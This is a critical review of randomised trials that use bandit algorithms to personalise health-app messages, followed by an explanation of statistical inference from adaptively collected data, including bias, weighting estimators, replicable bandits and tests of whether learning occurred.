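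### What each comparison group can show

Comparing users with a group that gets no messages measures the combined effect of being interrupted, the quality of the messages and the algorithm's choices. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sends people health tips by phone. In its main comparison, recipients took 3,088 steps a day and people who got no tips took 2,909. The 179-step difference could come entirely from the quality of the messages, in which case choosing among them at random would have worked just as well.

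To find out what the learning adds, researchers need a comparison group that gets messages equally often, chosen at random from the same set. They can also add a group whose messages follow a fixed rule, to see whether the algorithm does better than a rule an expert could write in advance.

The weakest design compares people only with how they were before the programme. People tend to join a programme for low mood when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better two months later without it (regression to the mean).

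Few studies of personalised health apps compare the algorithm with a separate group that gets messages at random. An earlier version of the PEARL paper, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 previous studies and pilots, and only DIAMANTE and its six-week pilot with students had a separate group that got the same messages at random. In another of the 11, with 27 diabetes patients, the comparison group got one fixed reminder a week, while the other patients could get a message chosen by the algorithm every day. The groups therefore differed in the number of messages as well as in how well the messages suited them.

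The table shows which comparisons six trials allow.

| Trial | What the algorithm chose | People analysed | Same messages at random? | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Exercise messages | 7,711 | Yes | Fixed rule; no messages |
| StayWell | Tips for coping with low mood | 1,121 | Yes | Daily mood question only |
| DIAMANTE | Messages about walking | 168 | Yes | Weekly mood question only |
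| REINFORCE | Messages about taking diabetes pills | 60 | No | No messages |
| Glucose pilot | Carbohydrate limits and walks after meals | 6 | No | Default advice to the same people, earlier |
| Diabetes-prevention trial | Notifications in a weight-loss app | 368 | No | Human coaching |

### The trial with all three comparisons

PEARL is the largest of these trials and the only one with random, fixed-rule and no-message groups. Between February and June 2024, Lee and colleagues enrolled 13,463 adults in the United States who said they took fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and randomised them to four groups of about 3,400. Three groups got one message a day from the same bank of about 155. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked the rest, which language models wrote. The 12 arms combined six message themes with two delivery times, and the app picked a message within the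 theme at random. The no-message group still got Fitbit's ordinary notifications, which include reminders to move, so the trial measured the effect of adding the new messages to those notifications.

The fixed rule used a survey that participants filled in at the start. They scored six possible barriers to exercise from 1 to 5, with a low score for a serious obstacle. The rule subtracted each score from 5 and sent messages about each barrier in proportion to the result. Someone who scored 2 for planning and 4 for ability would get three times as many messages about planning as about ability. People who preferred mornings or afternoons got 70% of their messages then.

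The next table gives the differences between groups in daily steps, adjusted for each group's steps before the trial. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups really respond alike. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. The P values here come from the preprint because the journal's table misprints two of them.

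| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | P value, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning against no messages | +296 | +210 | 0.01 |
| Learning against random | +218 | +147 | 0.08 |
| Learning against fixed rule | +238 | +135 | 0.10 |
| Random against no messages | +78 | +63 | 0.45 |
| Fixed rule against random | −20 | +12 | 0.88 |

In the first month the learning group did clearly better than all the others (P ≤ 0.005). But Lee and colleagues had planned to judge the trial on the second month, using the last four comparisons in the table, and none of those was significant. After correction for the four comparisons, the P values for learning against random choice and against the fixed rule are both about 0.20. The comparison with no messages was significant in the second month, but it was not one of the four, and it measures the effect of the whole system rather than of learning alone.

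The second-month result is inconclusive. The data are consistent with learning producing anything from 15 fewer to 309 more steps a day than random choice. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 200 steps, but step counts were so noisy that it had only about a two-in-three chance of doing so in the second month. A trial would need about 4,800 people per group, roughly two and a half times as many as the analysis included, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 147 steps (about a minute and a half of walking).

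#### How much the algorithm explored

Lee and colleagues describe their exploration rule inconsistently. They define ε in the usual way, as the probability of picking an arm at random, and report values of 0.7 and 0.8. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the algorithm's recommendation. The learning group got random messages 70 to 80% of the time under the first definition and 20 to 30% under the second.

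The results make the lower share of random messages more likely. Random messages should work equally well in both groups, so the learning group's 218-step advantage over the random group must come from the recommended messages. Each recommended message would have to add 730 to 1,090 steps more than a random one if the app followed its recommendations only 20 to 30% of the time, but 270 to 310 if it followed them 70 to 80% of the time. Even 270 is a lot, given that random messages added only about 78 steps over no messages.

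#### Who is in the analysis

The analysis covers 7,711 people, which is 57% of those who enrolled, although the paper reports 68%. Of the others, 1,522 withdrew and 1,511 did not wear the tracker enough. The analysis also excludes anyone whose tracker showed 8,000 or more steps a day before the trial. This presumably accounts for most of the remaining 2,719, who would have underestimated how much they walked.

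These losses were uneven. The analysis includes 59% of the learning group and 55% of the no-message group, which had the most withdrawals. If the least motivated people left the no-message group, those who remained would look more active than the whole group was, and the comparison would understate the system's benefit. Other kinds of losses could make it overstate the benefit. The comparison with random choice is less likely to be biased in these ways, because the analysis includes 57% of the random-choice group, and people in both that group and the learning group got a message every day.

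Lee and colleagues also registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov only after it had ended. Late registration usually raises the suspicion that researchers picked their main outcome after seeing the data. That suspicion is weaker here because Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating PEARL*, put a protocol in another public registry in the year of the trial, though they may have done so after the first results. Researchers choosing their comparisons afterwards would also be unlikely to pick four that all failed. Most of the team worked at Google, which owns Fitbit.

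Participants liked the algorithm's messages more. In the exit survey, 37% of the learning group rated the messages as well customised and relevant, compared with 27% of the random group and 25% of the fixed-rule group. However, only 39% of participants answered the survey. Some of the approval was also goodwill, because 11% of people who had never received a message rated the customisation favourably, and 49% of them would have recommended the messages to friends.

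### Two trials in which the learning group started behind

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) describes StayWell, a 60-day trial with 1,121 adults in the United States, excluding 97 others affected by a coding error. Each day the algorithm chose one of six kinds of tip, such as ways to tolerate distress or build a sense of mastery, or no tip, and one of three time windows. Three hours later, a text asked the user to rate their mood from 1 to 9, and the rating was the reward. A second group got tips and times at random, and a third got only the daily mood question.

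The researchers measured depression (out of 24 points) and anxiety (out of 21) with standard questionnaires at the start and the end. The scores below are for the 949 people who completed both.

| Group | Depression, start | Depression, end | Anxiety, start | Anxiety, end | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 11.52 | 8.38 | 10.56 | 7.62 | 74% |
| Random | 10.89 | 8.39 | 9.81 | 7.71 | 76% |
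| Mood question only | 10.91 | 8.25 | 9.95 | 7.77 | 81% |

All three groups improved by about a quarter, and the differences in improvement were not significant (P = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). The learning group improved slightly more on both scales, but it started slightly worse, and all three groups ended with almost the same scores. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. The group that got no tips answered the most mood questions, which suggests that the tips were a small burden. Comments on the ratings may also have been a burden, since people who got a comment after every rating answered 76% of the questions, while people who got one after a third of their ratings answered 80%.

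Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that daily mood ratings may themselves relieve depression by making people notice how they are doing. The trial had no group without the mood question, so it can't separate such an effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. People who began with moderate or severe depression improved by 4.5 points and people with milder symptoms by 0.5. Regression to the mean would also make people with the worst symptoms improve most.

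#### An algorithm that chose almost at random

The table gives the average number of days on which a person got each kind of message. These counts explain why the learning made so little difference.

| Kind of message | Random group | Learning group |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable activities | 8.10 | 8.34 |
| Building mastery | 8.45 | 7.98 |
| Tolerating distress | 8.48 | 8.17 |
| Helpful thinking | 8.22 | 8.26 |
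| Getting on with others | 8.27 | 8.44 |
| Looking after the body | 8.40 | 8.21 |
| No tip | 8.35 | 8.16 |

The equal averages do not hide strong preferences that differed between users and cancelled out. In both groups, the most messages of one kind that anyone received was 18, and the fewest was 1. If the algorithm had found a favourite for one user and sent it on half the days of the second month, after choosing at random in the first, that user would have received it about 19 times. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report that the learning group's choices were more varied than the random group's, but these figures do not support that. The algorithm may still have matched tips to particular days or times, which the counts can't show.

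The team trained a separate model for each user, using only that user's ratings. A typical user gave about 43 ratings, an average of about two for each of the 21 combinations of tip and time, which is too few to tell the good combinations from the bad.

After seeing these results, the researchers analyzed people with milder and more severe symptoms separately. Among the 403 with mild depression, the learning group improved by 1.18 points more than the random group (P = 0.03). The researchers conclude that the algorithm may help people with mild symptoms. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one of four subgroup tests, the other three found nothing, and the two groups received nearly the same mix of messages.

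#### DIAMANTE's rising trend

The most favourable result for a learning algorithm comes from the DIAMANTE trial (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). The trial recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression through San Francisco clinics and online. It planned for 276 participants but analysed only 168, partly because the pandemic interrupted recruitment. For 24 weeks, a Thompson sampler chose the daily step feedback, motivational message and delivery time for each person in one group. A second group got the same kinds of message, chosen at random, and a third got only a weekly question about mood.

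The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps. The learning group's line rises by 3.6 steps a day, or 606 steps (19%) over the whole trial. The random group's line rises by 1.6% and the third group's by 3.9%, both significantly less steeply than the learning group's. The last two columns below are based on these lines.

| Group | Steps at the start | Change per day | Steps at the end | Average over 24 weeks |
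|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3,197 | +3.6 | 3,803 | 3,500 |
| Random | 3,698 | +0.4 | 3,757 | 3,727 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | +0.8 | 3,616 | 3,548 |

The learning group started lowest, ended 46 steps ahead of the random group, and on average walked the least. The difference at the start was not significant, so it was probably luck, and a group that starts low by luck tends to rise. The model also gives each person their own starting level but not their own trend. People's activity usually drifts up or down over six months for personal reasons, and when it does, the model overstates how certain the difference between the group trends is.

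The algorithm also sent more messages, about 1.85 a day compared with 1.56 in the random group. It left out the feedback on 6% of days and the motivational message on 9%, while the random group went without them on 20% and 24%. If more messages work better, always sending both would have done as well without learning. A fairer comparison would have given the random group as many messages as the learning group. Unlike in StayWell, the algorithm developed clear preferences. It sent messages about the benefits of exercise on 37% of days, compared with 25% in the random group.

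The rise was steeper among the 63 people from the clinics, who gained 31%, than among those recruited online, who gained 12%. In the online group, the trend did not differ significantly from that of the random or mood-question groups. So the overall finding depends heavily on about 20 clinic patients per group.

### Trials of a whole programme

In the REINFORCE trial, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*) gave 60 patients at a Boston hospital electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 of them also got a daily text about taking their diabetes pills. A contextual bandit chose features of the text, such as whether it stressed the benefits of the pills or the dangers of missing them, and whether it mentioned loved ones. The reward was the share of that day's doses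 that the patient took.

The patients who got texts took 74.3% of their doses and the others took 67.7%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, the difference was 13.6 points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1 (P = 0.047). Adjustment can make a comparison fairer, but an estimate that doubles after adjustment for a few patient characteristics is fragile. The researchers had expected patients' adherence to vary by about 12.5 points, but it varied by about 30. With that much variation, the unadjusted difference has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

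A reported benefit for one subgroup is even less certain. The texts appeared to raise adherence by 34 points (37 in the abstract) among the 34 patients whose blood sugar was only moderately high, and had no clear effect among the rest.

Any true gain can be credited only to the programme as a whole, not to the learning, because the trial had no group that got ordinary texts. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. As a sign of learning, they report that by the end of the trial the features of the texts explained over 40% of the daily variation in pill-taking. But the algorithm could choose those features based on the patient's characteristics. If it tended to send one kind of text to patients who already took their pills reliably, that kind would predict good adherence without causing it.

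#### Six researchers and their blood sugar

The bandit in *Personalized Glucose Management With AI* (Hotta, Kytö and colleagues, 2026) had a much more direct reward, based on how little the user's blood sugar rose in the 90 minutes after a meal. Each of its 60 arms combined a limit on carbohydrates with a minimum length of walk after the meal. The algorithm predicted what the user would actually eat and how far they would walk after each piece of advice, then predicted the effect on blood sugar.

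Six healthy researchers followed default advice for six days, then the algorithm's advice for three. The average reward, a score calculated from blood sugar using an S-shaped curve, rose from 0.65 to 0.80 (P = 0.04). Carbohydrates fell from 61 to 39 grams per meal, and walks lengthened from 14 minutes to 19. The paper reports a 23% improvement in glucose responses, but the 23% is the rise in the reward, not the change in blood sugar itself.

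The design can't show that the algorithm caused the change. Everyone had the default advice first, so practice with the app or growing enthusiasm could have produced the same gain, and the participants were research colleagues who may well have wanted the method to work. The algorithm also updated its advice only once. The study is still interesting because its arms differed far more than motivational messages do, since eating 20 grams of carbohydrate instead of 80 changes anyone's blood sugar.

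#### An app against human coaches

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomised 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to an app or an online course with human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had reached a goal that combined targets for weight, exercise and blood sugar. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app no worse than coaching if its success rate was unlikely to be more than 15 percentage points lower. The app met this standard, since the plausible shortfall was at most 8 points.

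More people started the app than the course (93% against 83%), and *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that more finished it (64% against 50%). These are good results for an automated programme, but they provide very little evidence on whether users do better with a bandit than with random or fixed choices, because reinforcement learning only picked the app's notifications. The app also came with a digital scale, lessons, challenges, and tools for tracking weight and exercise, and the trial had no group that got all of these with randomly chosen notifications.

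*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026) reports that only 29% of the 128 people who answered a survey agreed that the notifications, the part of the intervention that learned, had helped them reach their goals, compared with 50% for the scale and 47% for weight tracking. The paper describes the contribution of AI personalisation as uncertain. Opinions are a poor measure of effect, since a notification can get someone walking without being remembered a year later, but nothing else in the trial separates the effect of the notifications from that of the other features.

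### Why the gains are small

The best-supported explanation is that the messages do little however they are chosen, so choosing among them well can't achieve much. In PEARL, random messages added 63 steps a day over no messages in the second month, but the margin of error includes zero. In StayWell, depression scores fell by 2.50 points with random tips and 2.66 with none. In DIAMANTE, steps rose more slowly in the group that got random messages than in the group that got one question a week. In the student trial of exercise messages, better writing also raised ratings far more than a bandit did.

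Users could still respond very differently to a message whose average effect is small. If a message adds 200 steps for half its readers and subtracts 200 for the other half, its average effect is zero, but an algorithm that could tell the two groups apart and sent it only to the first would raise the average by 100 steps. The first month of PEARL is the only result that hints at such differences, because the algorithm's choices added more steps than the messages did on average.

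Having too few decision points is a convincing explanation for StayWell's results, because each user's model had only about 43 ratings. It is an unconvincing explanation for PEARL's, because PEARL's algorithm pooled up to 200,000 choices from about 3,400 people, which is plenty for finding the best theme overall. With only 60 days per person for 12 arms, the algorithm could not have learned much about anyone's individual taste. But it could use other people's data to predict what would suit someone of the same age, weight and usual step count, and these fixed traits mattered most to its predictions.

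It is much less clear whether users differ enough for personal choices to matter. REINFORCE sorted its 29 patients by how they responded to each kind of text, and 16 responded about equally to all of them. But where a patient had fewer than 25 responses to a kind of text, the researchers filled in the average, which makes patients look more alike than they are. PEARL's fixed rule matched messages to the barriers people reported and did no better than chance, but that shows only that those survey answers were a poor guide. The themes it chose most often included messages that told people to use stairs or pavements, and some users replied that they had none.

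None of the six trials had a comparison group in which everyone got the single best option. PEARL's algorithm sent more messages about ability, and more in the afternoon, than chance would have. If those were the better choices for most people, sending everybody an afternoon message about ability could have produced the whole gain, with no learning after the first few weeks. Such a group is hard to include because nobody knows the best option until the trial has run, but a second trial could use the best option from the first.

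Fading novelty has the least support in these data. The learning group's lead over the no-message group in PEARL fell from 296 steps to 210, but a day-by-day model of the same data estimates that the lead shrank by 0.6 steps a day, with an uncertainty of 2.8 either way, so it could have been growing. Steps also fell in the second month among people who got no messages, so at least part of the decline in steps is people returning to their habits after the excitement of joining a study. Lee and colleagues blame the reward, which counts only the next 24 hours, so the algorithm doesn't optimize for long-term interest.

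In the diabetes-prevention trial, people opened the app less and less over the year, but the researchers can't tell whether they got bored or had learned what they needed. In DIAMANTE, by contrast, the learning group's steps kept rising for six months, though from a low start and with about 55 people per group. The first HeartSteps trial is still the clearest evidence that suggestions lose their effect, but it ran for only six weeks with a few dozen people.

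## What can be concluded from data that a bandit collected

PEARL randomly assigned participants to receive either messages chosen by a learning algorithm or messages chosen at random, so comparing the two groups is sound in principle. Researchers usually also want to know how well each message works and whether the algorithm learned anything. They have to answer these questions with data that the algorithm collected while changing its own choices, which distorts the data.

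Suppose a breathing exercise helps exactly half the time. An assistant tries it once with each new user, and a second time only if the first try helped. Half of the users end with 0 successes in 1 try, a quarter with 1 in 2, and a quarter with 2 in 2. The users' recorded success rates average 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5.

The error arises because the assistant tries an arm again only after a lucky first result. The second try pulls the record back towards 50% on average, but an unlucky first result is never corrected. A researcher with 1,000 such users could find the correct rate by adding up all the tries instead of averaging the users' rates, which would give about 750 successes in 1,500 tries. This works only because the assistant ran separately for each user. An algorithm that pools everyone's data produces a single run with one record for each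 arm, so there are no separate records to add up.

Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that the plain average has an expected value below the true rate for every arm, including the best one, under two conditions. A better record must never make the algorithm less likely to choose an arm, and when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's record must not affect which other arm it chooses. Greedy, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a common upper-confidence-bound rule meet both conditions. The paper gives an exact formula for a greedy algorithm that tries two arms once each and gives the third try to the leader. If the true success rates are 60% for the walk and 50% for the exercise, and ties go to the exercise, the recorded rates average 54% for the walk and 42.5% for the exercise.

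The bias in an arm's recorded success rate shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose an assistant splits 75 offers equally between two arms that both work half the time, then gives 90% of the next 75 offers to whichever arm is ahead. Each arm's recorded rate averages about 49%. That error is only a fifth as large as the ordinary uncertainty of such an estimate.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

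An ordinary 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Its formula assumes that chance does not affect how often each arm is tried. This assumption fails when two arms are equally good, because a bandit can favour one arm in one run and the other in the next. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) simulated two identical arms under six algorithms with strong regret guarantees. For all six, the ordinary intervals contained the true value much less often than they should.

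This matters for health apps because their messages often differ little. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves that under standard Thompson sampling, ordinary confidence intervals can be valid for some arms and invalid for others in the same dataset, and it gives corrected ones. Other theorists change the algorithm so that the ordinary formula works again. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty to stabilize how often each arm is tried, and *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) gives conditions under which a bandit can have both valid intervals and nearly the best possible regret.

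### Weighting by the recorded probabilities

Analysts can also correct the estimates afterwards if the algorithm chose at random and stored the probability of each choice. To estimate an arm's average reward, inverse-probability weighting divides each reward from that arm by the probability that the algorithm would choose it, counts a zero whenever the algorithm chose another arm, and averages over all the decision points. A reward from an arm that had a 10% chance of being chosen counts ten times, to make up for the times the algorithm chose another arm.

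The method doesn't work for the assistant that drops the exercise after one failure, because weighting can't replace results that were never collected. Suppose instead that it repeats the exercise with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure.

| First try | Second try | Chance of this record | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 22.5% | 1 | 1.06 |
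| Success | Failure | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success | None | 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure | Success | 2.5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Failure | Failure | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | None | 45% | 0 | 0 |

Over many runs, the plain average has a mean of 40% and the weighted estimate has a mean of 50%, which is the true success rate. But the weighted estimate is right on average partly because it is 500% in one run out of 40. A researcher has only one run, and such rare extreme values also make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable.

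Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, tame the extremes in two steps. They begin with a prediction of the arm's reward and use the weighted data only to correct it:

score = prediction + (reward − prediction) / probability

If the algorithm chose another arm, the score is just the prediction. A poor prediction adds noise but no bias, as long as it uses only earlier data. In the example, predicting 0.5 for a try with probability 0.1 cuts the variance of that score from 4.75 to 2.5. The final estimate gives less weight to scores from times when the arm had a low probability, with weights chosen so that the total variance is nearly the same in every run. The weighting introduces a small bias that disappears in long experiments, and the resulting intervals are valid even if the choice probabilities never settle.

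The method can't help with an arm that the algorithm tries only a few times. It also assumes that every decision point draws from the same distribution of outcomes, so it does not apply when a user gets tired of messages.

Giving every arm a minimum probability, as HeartSteps does, prevents the most extreme weights. Li and colleagues show how to set these minimums in advance for users who habituate, so that the later analysis can detect an effect of a given size. But a minimum doesn't make ordinary confidence intervals valid, because when two arms are equally good, the bandit can still favor one in some runs and the other in others.

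### When one user's results change another's treatment

Suppose Oralytics's first fifteen participants happen to brush well after prompts. The next Sunday's update raises the probability of a prompt for everyone, so everyone's later records depend on those fifteen participants' chance results. The records are no longer independent, although standard analyses assume they are.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, proved that the usual formula can make the margin of error too small when a bandit collected the data. Their correction, the adaptive sandwich estimator, accounts for how much a different sample of users would have changed the algorithm's choice probabilities, and how much that would have changed the final estimate. It remains valid when responses drift over time, when one offer affects the response to the next,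 and when the bandit's reward model is wrong, all of which are likely in a health app.

It requires many users and choice probabilities that approach a fixed target as the number of users grows. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, finding a powerful and robust method that works on data from any large class of learning algorithms is an open problem.

The dependence also affects comparisons between groups. PEARL's learning group was a single run of an algorithm that pooled data across its members. A margin of error that treats those 3,400 members as independent therefore doesn't account for how the results could have differed if the algorithm had settled on other messages.

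### Two runs of the same trial

Some algorithms don't converge, however many users take part. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a trial that has two decision points. A message has no effect at the first and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, as it might if people had lost patience with it.

An epsilon-greedy algorithm sends a message to each user with probability one half at the first decision point, then compares the average reward with and without the message. The true difference is zero, so which one looks better is due to chance. If ε is 0.1, the algorithm sends the message to 95% of users at the second decision point in half of all trials and to 5% in the other half. The average reward per decision point is about −0.119 in the first case and −0.006 in the second. With 100,000 users, the ordinary margin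 of error is about 0.004, so two teams running the same trial could publish precise but incompatible results. Adding more users doesn't help, because the intervals shrink while the gap between the two outcomes stays the same.

Thompson sampling also fails, but over a continuous range of outcomes. Its probability of sending the message at the second decision point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average reward can be anywhere between −0.125 and 0.

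Each published average would be correct for its own trial but a poor guide to what happens when a health service runs the same algorithm on new people, which is usually what the trial was meant to predict.

#### A smooth rule

The cause is the sharp cut at zero. An estimated benefit of +0.01 sends epsilon-greedy to one extreme and −0.01 sends it to the other. Zhang and colleagues call a bandit replicable if its learned probabilities in independent repetitions of a trial come ever closer together as the number of users grows. Boltzmann sampling meets this definition if its steepness stays fixed. With two options and a minimum probability of 0.1, its formula is

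probability = 0.1 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(−s × estimated benefit))

where s sets the steepness. If s is 10, estimated benefits of +0.01 and −0.01 give probabilities of 52% and 48%, while a benefit of 0.5 gives 89%.

The table shows their simulations. In the artificial trials, messages affected later responses and each user had 50 decision points. In the others, the simulated users came from the Oralytics pilot data. The last two columns show how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

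| Simulated trial | Rule | Average reward | Ordinary formula | Adaptive sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 100 users | Epsilon-greedy | 0.43 | 61.1% | Not applicable |
| Artificial, 100 users | Boltzmann | 0.21 | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Artificial, 1,000 users | Epsilon-greedy | 0.46 | 23.1% | Not applicable |
| Artificial, 1,000 users | Boltzmann | 0.21 | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Oralytics, 100 users | Epsilon-greedy | 94.1 s | 95.1% | Not applicable |
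| Oralytics, 100 users | Boltzmann | 94.0 s | 94.2% | 94.8% |

In the artificial trials, the smooth rule earned less than half as much reward as epsilon-greedy, though more than the 0.05 earned by coin toss. In the Oralytics simulation it lost almost no reward, but epsilon-greedy's ordinary intervals were fine there too. A team designing a trial can't know beforehand which case its users will resemble. The smooth rule protects against unreliable intervals, but it can give up a lot of reward. Whether an algorithm can be replicable and still have the best possible regret is an open question.

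Thompson sampling sets the probability of sending a prompt by averaging, over its current belief about the prompt's benefit, a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero benefit. As a safeguard, the Oralytics algorithm averages an S-shaped curve instead, as Trella and colleagues describe. If a prompt truly does nothing, more data push the probability towards the middle of the curve in every repetition of the trial, whereas under plain Thompson sampling it would keep fluctuating.

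### When the bandit's formula is wrong

An algorithm with a sharp cut can also fail to replicate when users' responses never change, if its formula has the wrong shape. Suppose a suggestion adds 0.33 to the reward of a completely calm user and of an extremely stressed one, but lowers it by 0.17 for a user halfway between. The best straight line through this curve is flat at zero. A bandit that fits a straight line will therefore estimate a slight tilt by chance, and may send suggestions mostly to stressed users in one trial and mostly to calm users in the next. The data it collects then reinforce the tilt. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this curve, a coefficient in the later analysis varied about as much between trials of a million users as between trials of 100,000.

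Designers deliberately choose simple formulas, so a mismatch with the true relationship is normal. Guo and Xu (2025) showed in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* that this mismatch also affects one long run of decisions. If the true relationship is not linear, LinUCB, which combines upper confidence bounds with a linear formula, can keep oscillating or end up in different places in different runs. The usual confidence intervals then fail.

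Their 2026 revision gives a weighted estimator that does not need a correct reward model in either the bandit or the analysis. It requires the inverse of the choice probabilities to stabilize, which is more likely if the algorithm ignores the context or turns its estimates into probabilities smoothly. In a simulation that Guo and Xu calibrated to the first HeartSteps trial, the estimator's intervals were reliable. However, the theory assumes that an offer has no effect on later contexts or responses. The adaptive sandwich estimator allows such effects and suits trials with many users and a fixed number of decision points each, as in most health apps.

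### Testing whether the algorithm learned anything

Graphs of a bandit's estimates can be just as misleading as its averages. An algorithm that happens to get good results after a few suggestions raises its estimate of their benefit, and the graph for that user then looks like successful learning. Ghosh and colleagues devised a test of how often such a graph would appear if there were nothing to learn:

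1. Fit the algorithm's reward formula to the user's data, and keep the part of each reward that the formula leaves unexplained.
2. Set the benefit of a suggestion to zero, and leave the baseline, the recorded contexts and the unexplained parts as they were.
3. Rerun the algorithm 500 times in this simulated world, with new random choices each time.
4. Compare the pattern in the real data with the patterns in the reruns.

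#### HeartSteps

In the 90-day HeartSteps trial, 63 of the 91 users had enough usable data for the test. For 18 of the 63, the algorithm's estimate favoured sending a suggestion on at least 90% of days or on at most 10%. About a fifth of the reruns produced a count at least that extreme, so these 18 apparently firm conclusions about individual users are not evidence of learning.

The direction of the estimates is more informative. The estimate favoured sending a suggestion for 17 of the 18 users, and no rerun had that many such users. The reruns mostly produced users for whom sending looked consistently useless, probably because the algorithm compares the benefit with a threshold that allows for fatigue, and a suggestion with no effect tends to fall below it. The difference is good evidence that suggestions helped some people. However, Ghosh and colleagues split the users by direction only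 as a refinement of the first analysis, and they call the whole exercise exploratory. Taken individually, 13 of the 18 users' patterns almost never arose by chance, and the other five could have.

The same method can test whether a feature of the context affected the estimated benefit. For this test, the simulation keeps the suggestion's general benefit and removes only that feature's influence on it.

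| Feature | Users with enough data | Users whose estimates consistently depended on it | Reruns without a real influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in recent steps | 60 | 39 | Never close to 39 |
| Location | 12 | 7 | Never as many as 7 |
| Engagement with the app | 43 | 4 | Typically more than 4 |

Variation and location passed the test, but engagement did not, although the designers had expected it to be useful. One user's suggestions had seemed to help only at hours when their step count had been steady. That pattern also passed, since one as strong appeared in just one of the 500 reruns.

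The reruns start from the same prior as the real algorithm, so the prior alone can't explain the difference. They also use the algorithm's own linear formula to simulate the user, so if the formula is poor, the simulation is too. Passing the test means that the estimates responded to something real, but it doesn't show that anyone walked more as a result.

#### Oralytics

Trella and colleagues ran the test on 16 situations, which combined morning or evening, poor or good recent brushing, few or many recent prompts, and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. They highlight three:

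| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, 28 s of recent brushing, prompts at 20% of decision points, app not opened | A prompt helps | Held up |
| Morning, 100 s, prompts at 45%, app opened | A prompt does not help | Held up |
| Morning, 28 s, prompts at 45%, app not opened | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

The graph for the last situation rose steadily through the trial and would have been easy to present as a success. The other two are interesting because they go against the prior, under which prompts worked only for people who had opened the app. They also differ from each other in brushing and in the number of recent prompts, so app use may not be the reason. With 16 situations, one or two might pass by luck, so these results are better used to design the next version of the algorithm than to advise dentists.

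Even when a bandit has learned something real, acting on it may help only a little. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) provides confidence intervals for how much the best rule of a given kind would improve on a baseline, such as sending nothing to anyone.

### Helping present participants or later ones

Each time a bandit shifts an offer away from a weak arm, it helps someone in the trial but collects one less observation of that arm. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects. The study first simulated ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where either one message was better by 0.125 or the better message depended on the user's mood. The table gives the power of the analysis, its chance of detecting an effect that exists.

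| Effect to detect | Ratings | Contextual Thompson sampling | Equal random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message better than the other | 100 | 72% | 87% |
| One message better than the other | 1,000 | 97% | 100% |
| Effect of mood on ratings, where the best message depends on mood | 100 | 41% | 95% |
| Effect of mood on ratings, where the best message depends on mood | 1,000 | 47% | 100% |

More data solve the problem in the upper half of the table but hardly help in the lower half. In those cases, the algorithm soon sends one message to nearly everyone in a high mood and the other to nearly everyone in a low mood, so the analyst can't separate the effects of mood and message. The participants benefited, since in that scenario people in a high mood gave ratings 0.14 higher than under random choice. When the two messages were equally good, the analysis wrongly found a difference in 7% of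 the trials with 1,000 ratings, compared with 4% under random choice.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many people will use the system later. With 100 ratings and a better message that rates 0.125 points higher, any algorithm can add at most 100 × 0.0625 = 6.25 points in total over random choice. Suppose the team adopts the better message only if the trial detects the difference. Thompson sampling is 15 percentage points more likely to miss it, so later users lose an average of 0.15 × 0.125, or about 0.019 points per message. After about 330 later messages, this loss exceeds the largest possible gain. The loss would be smaller if the team adopted the leading message without a test.

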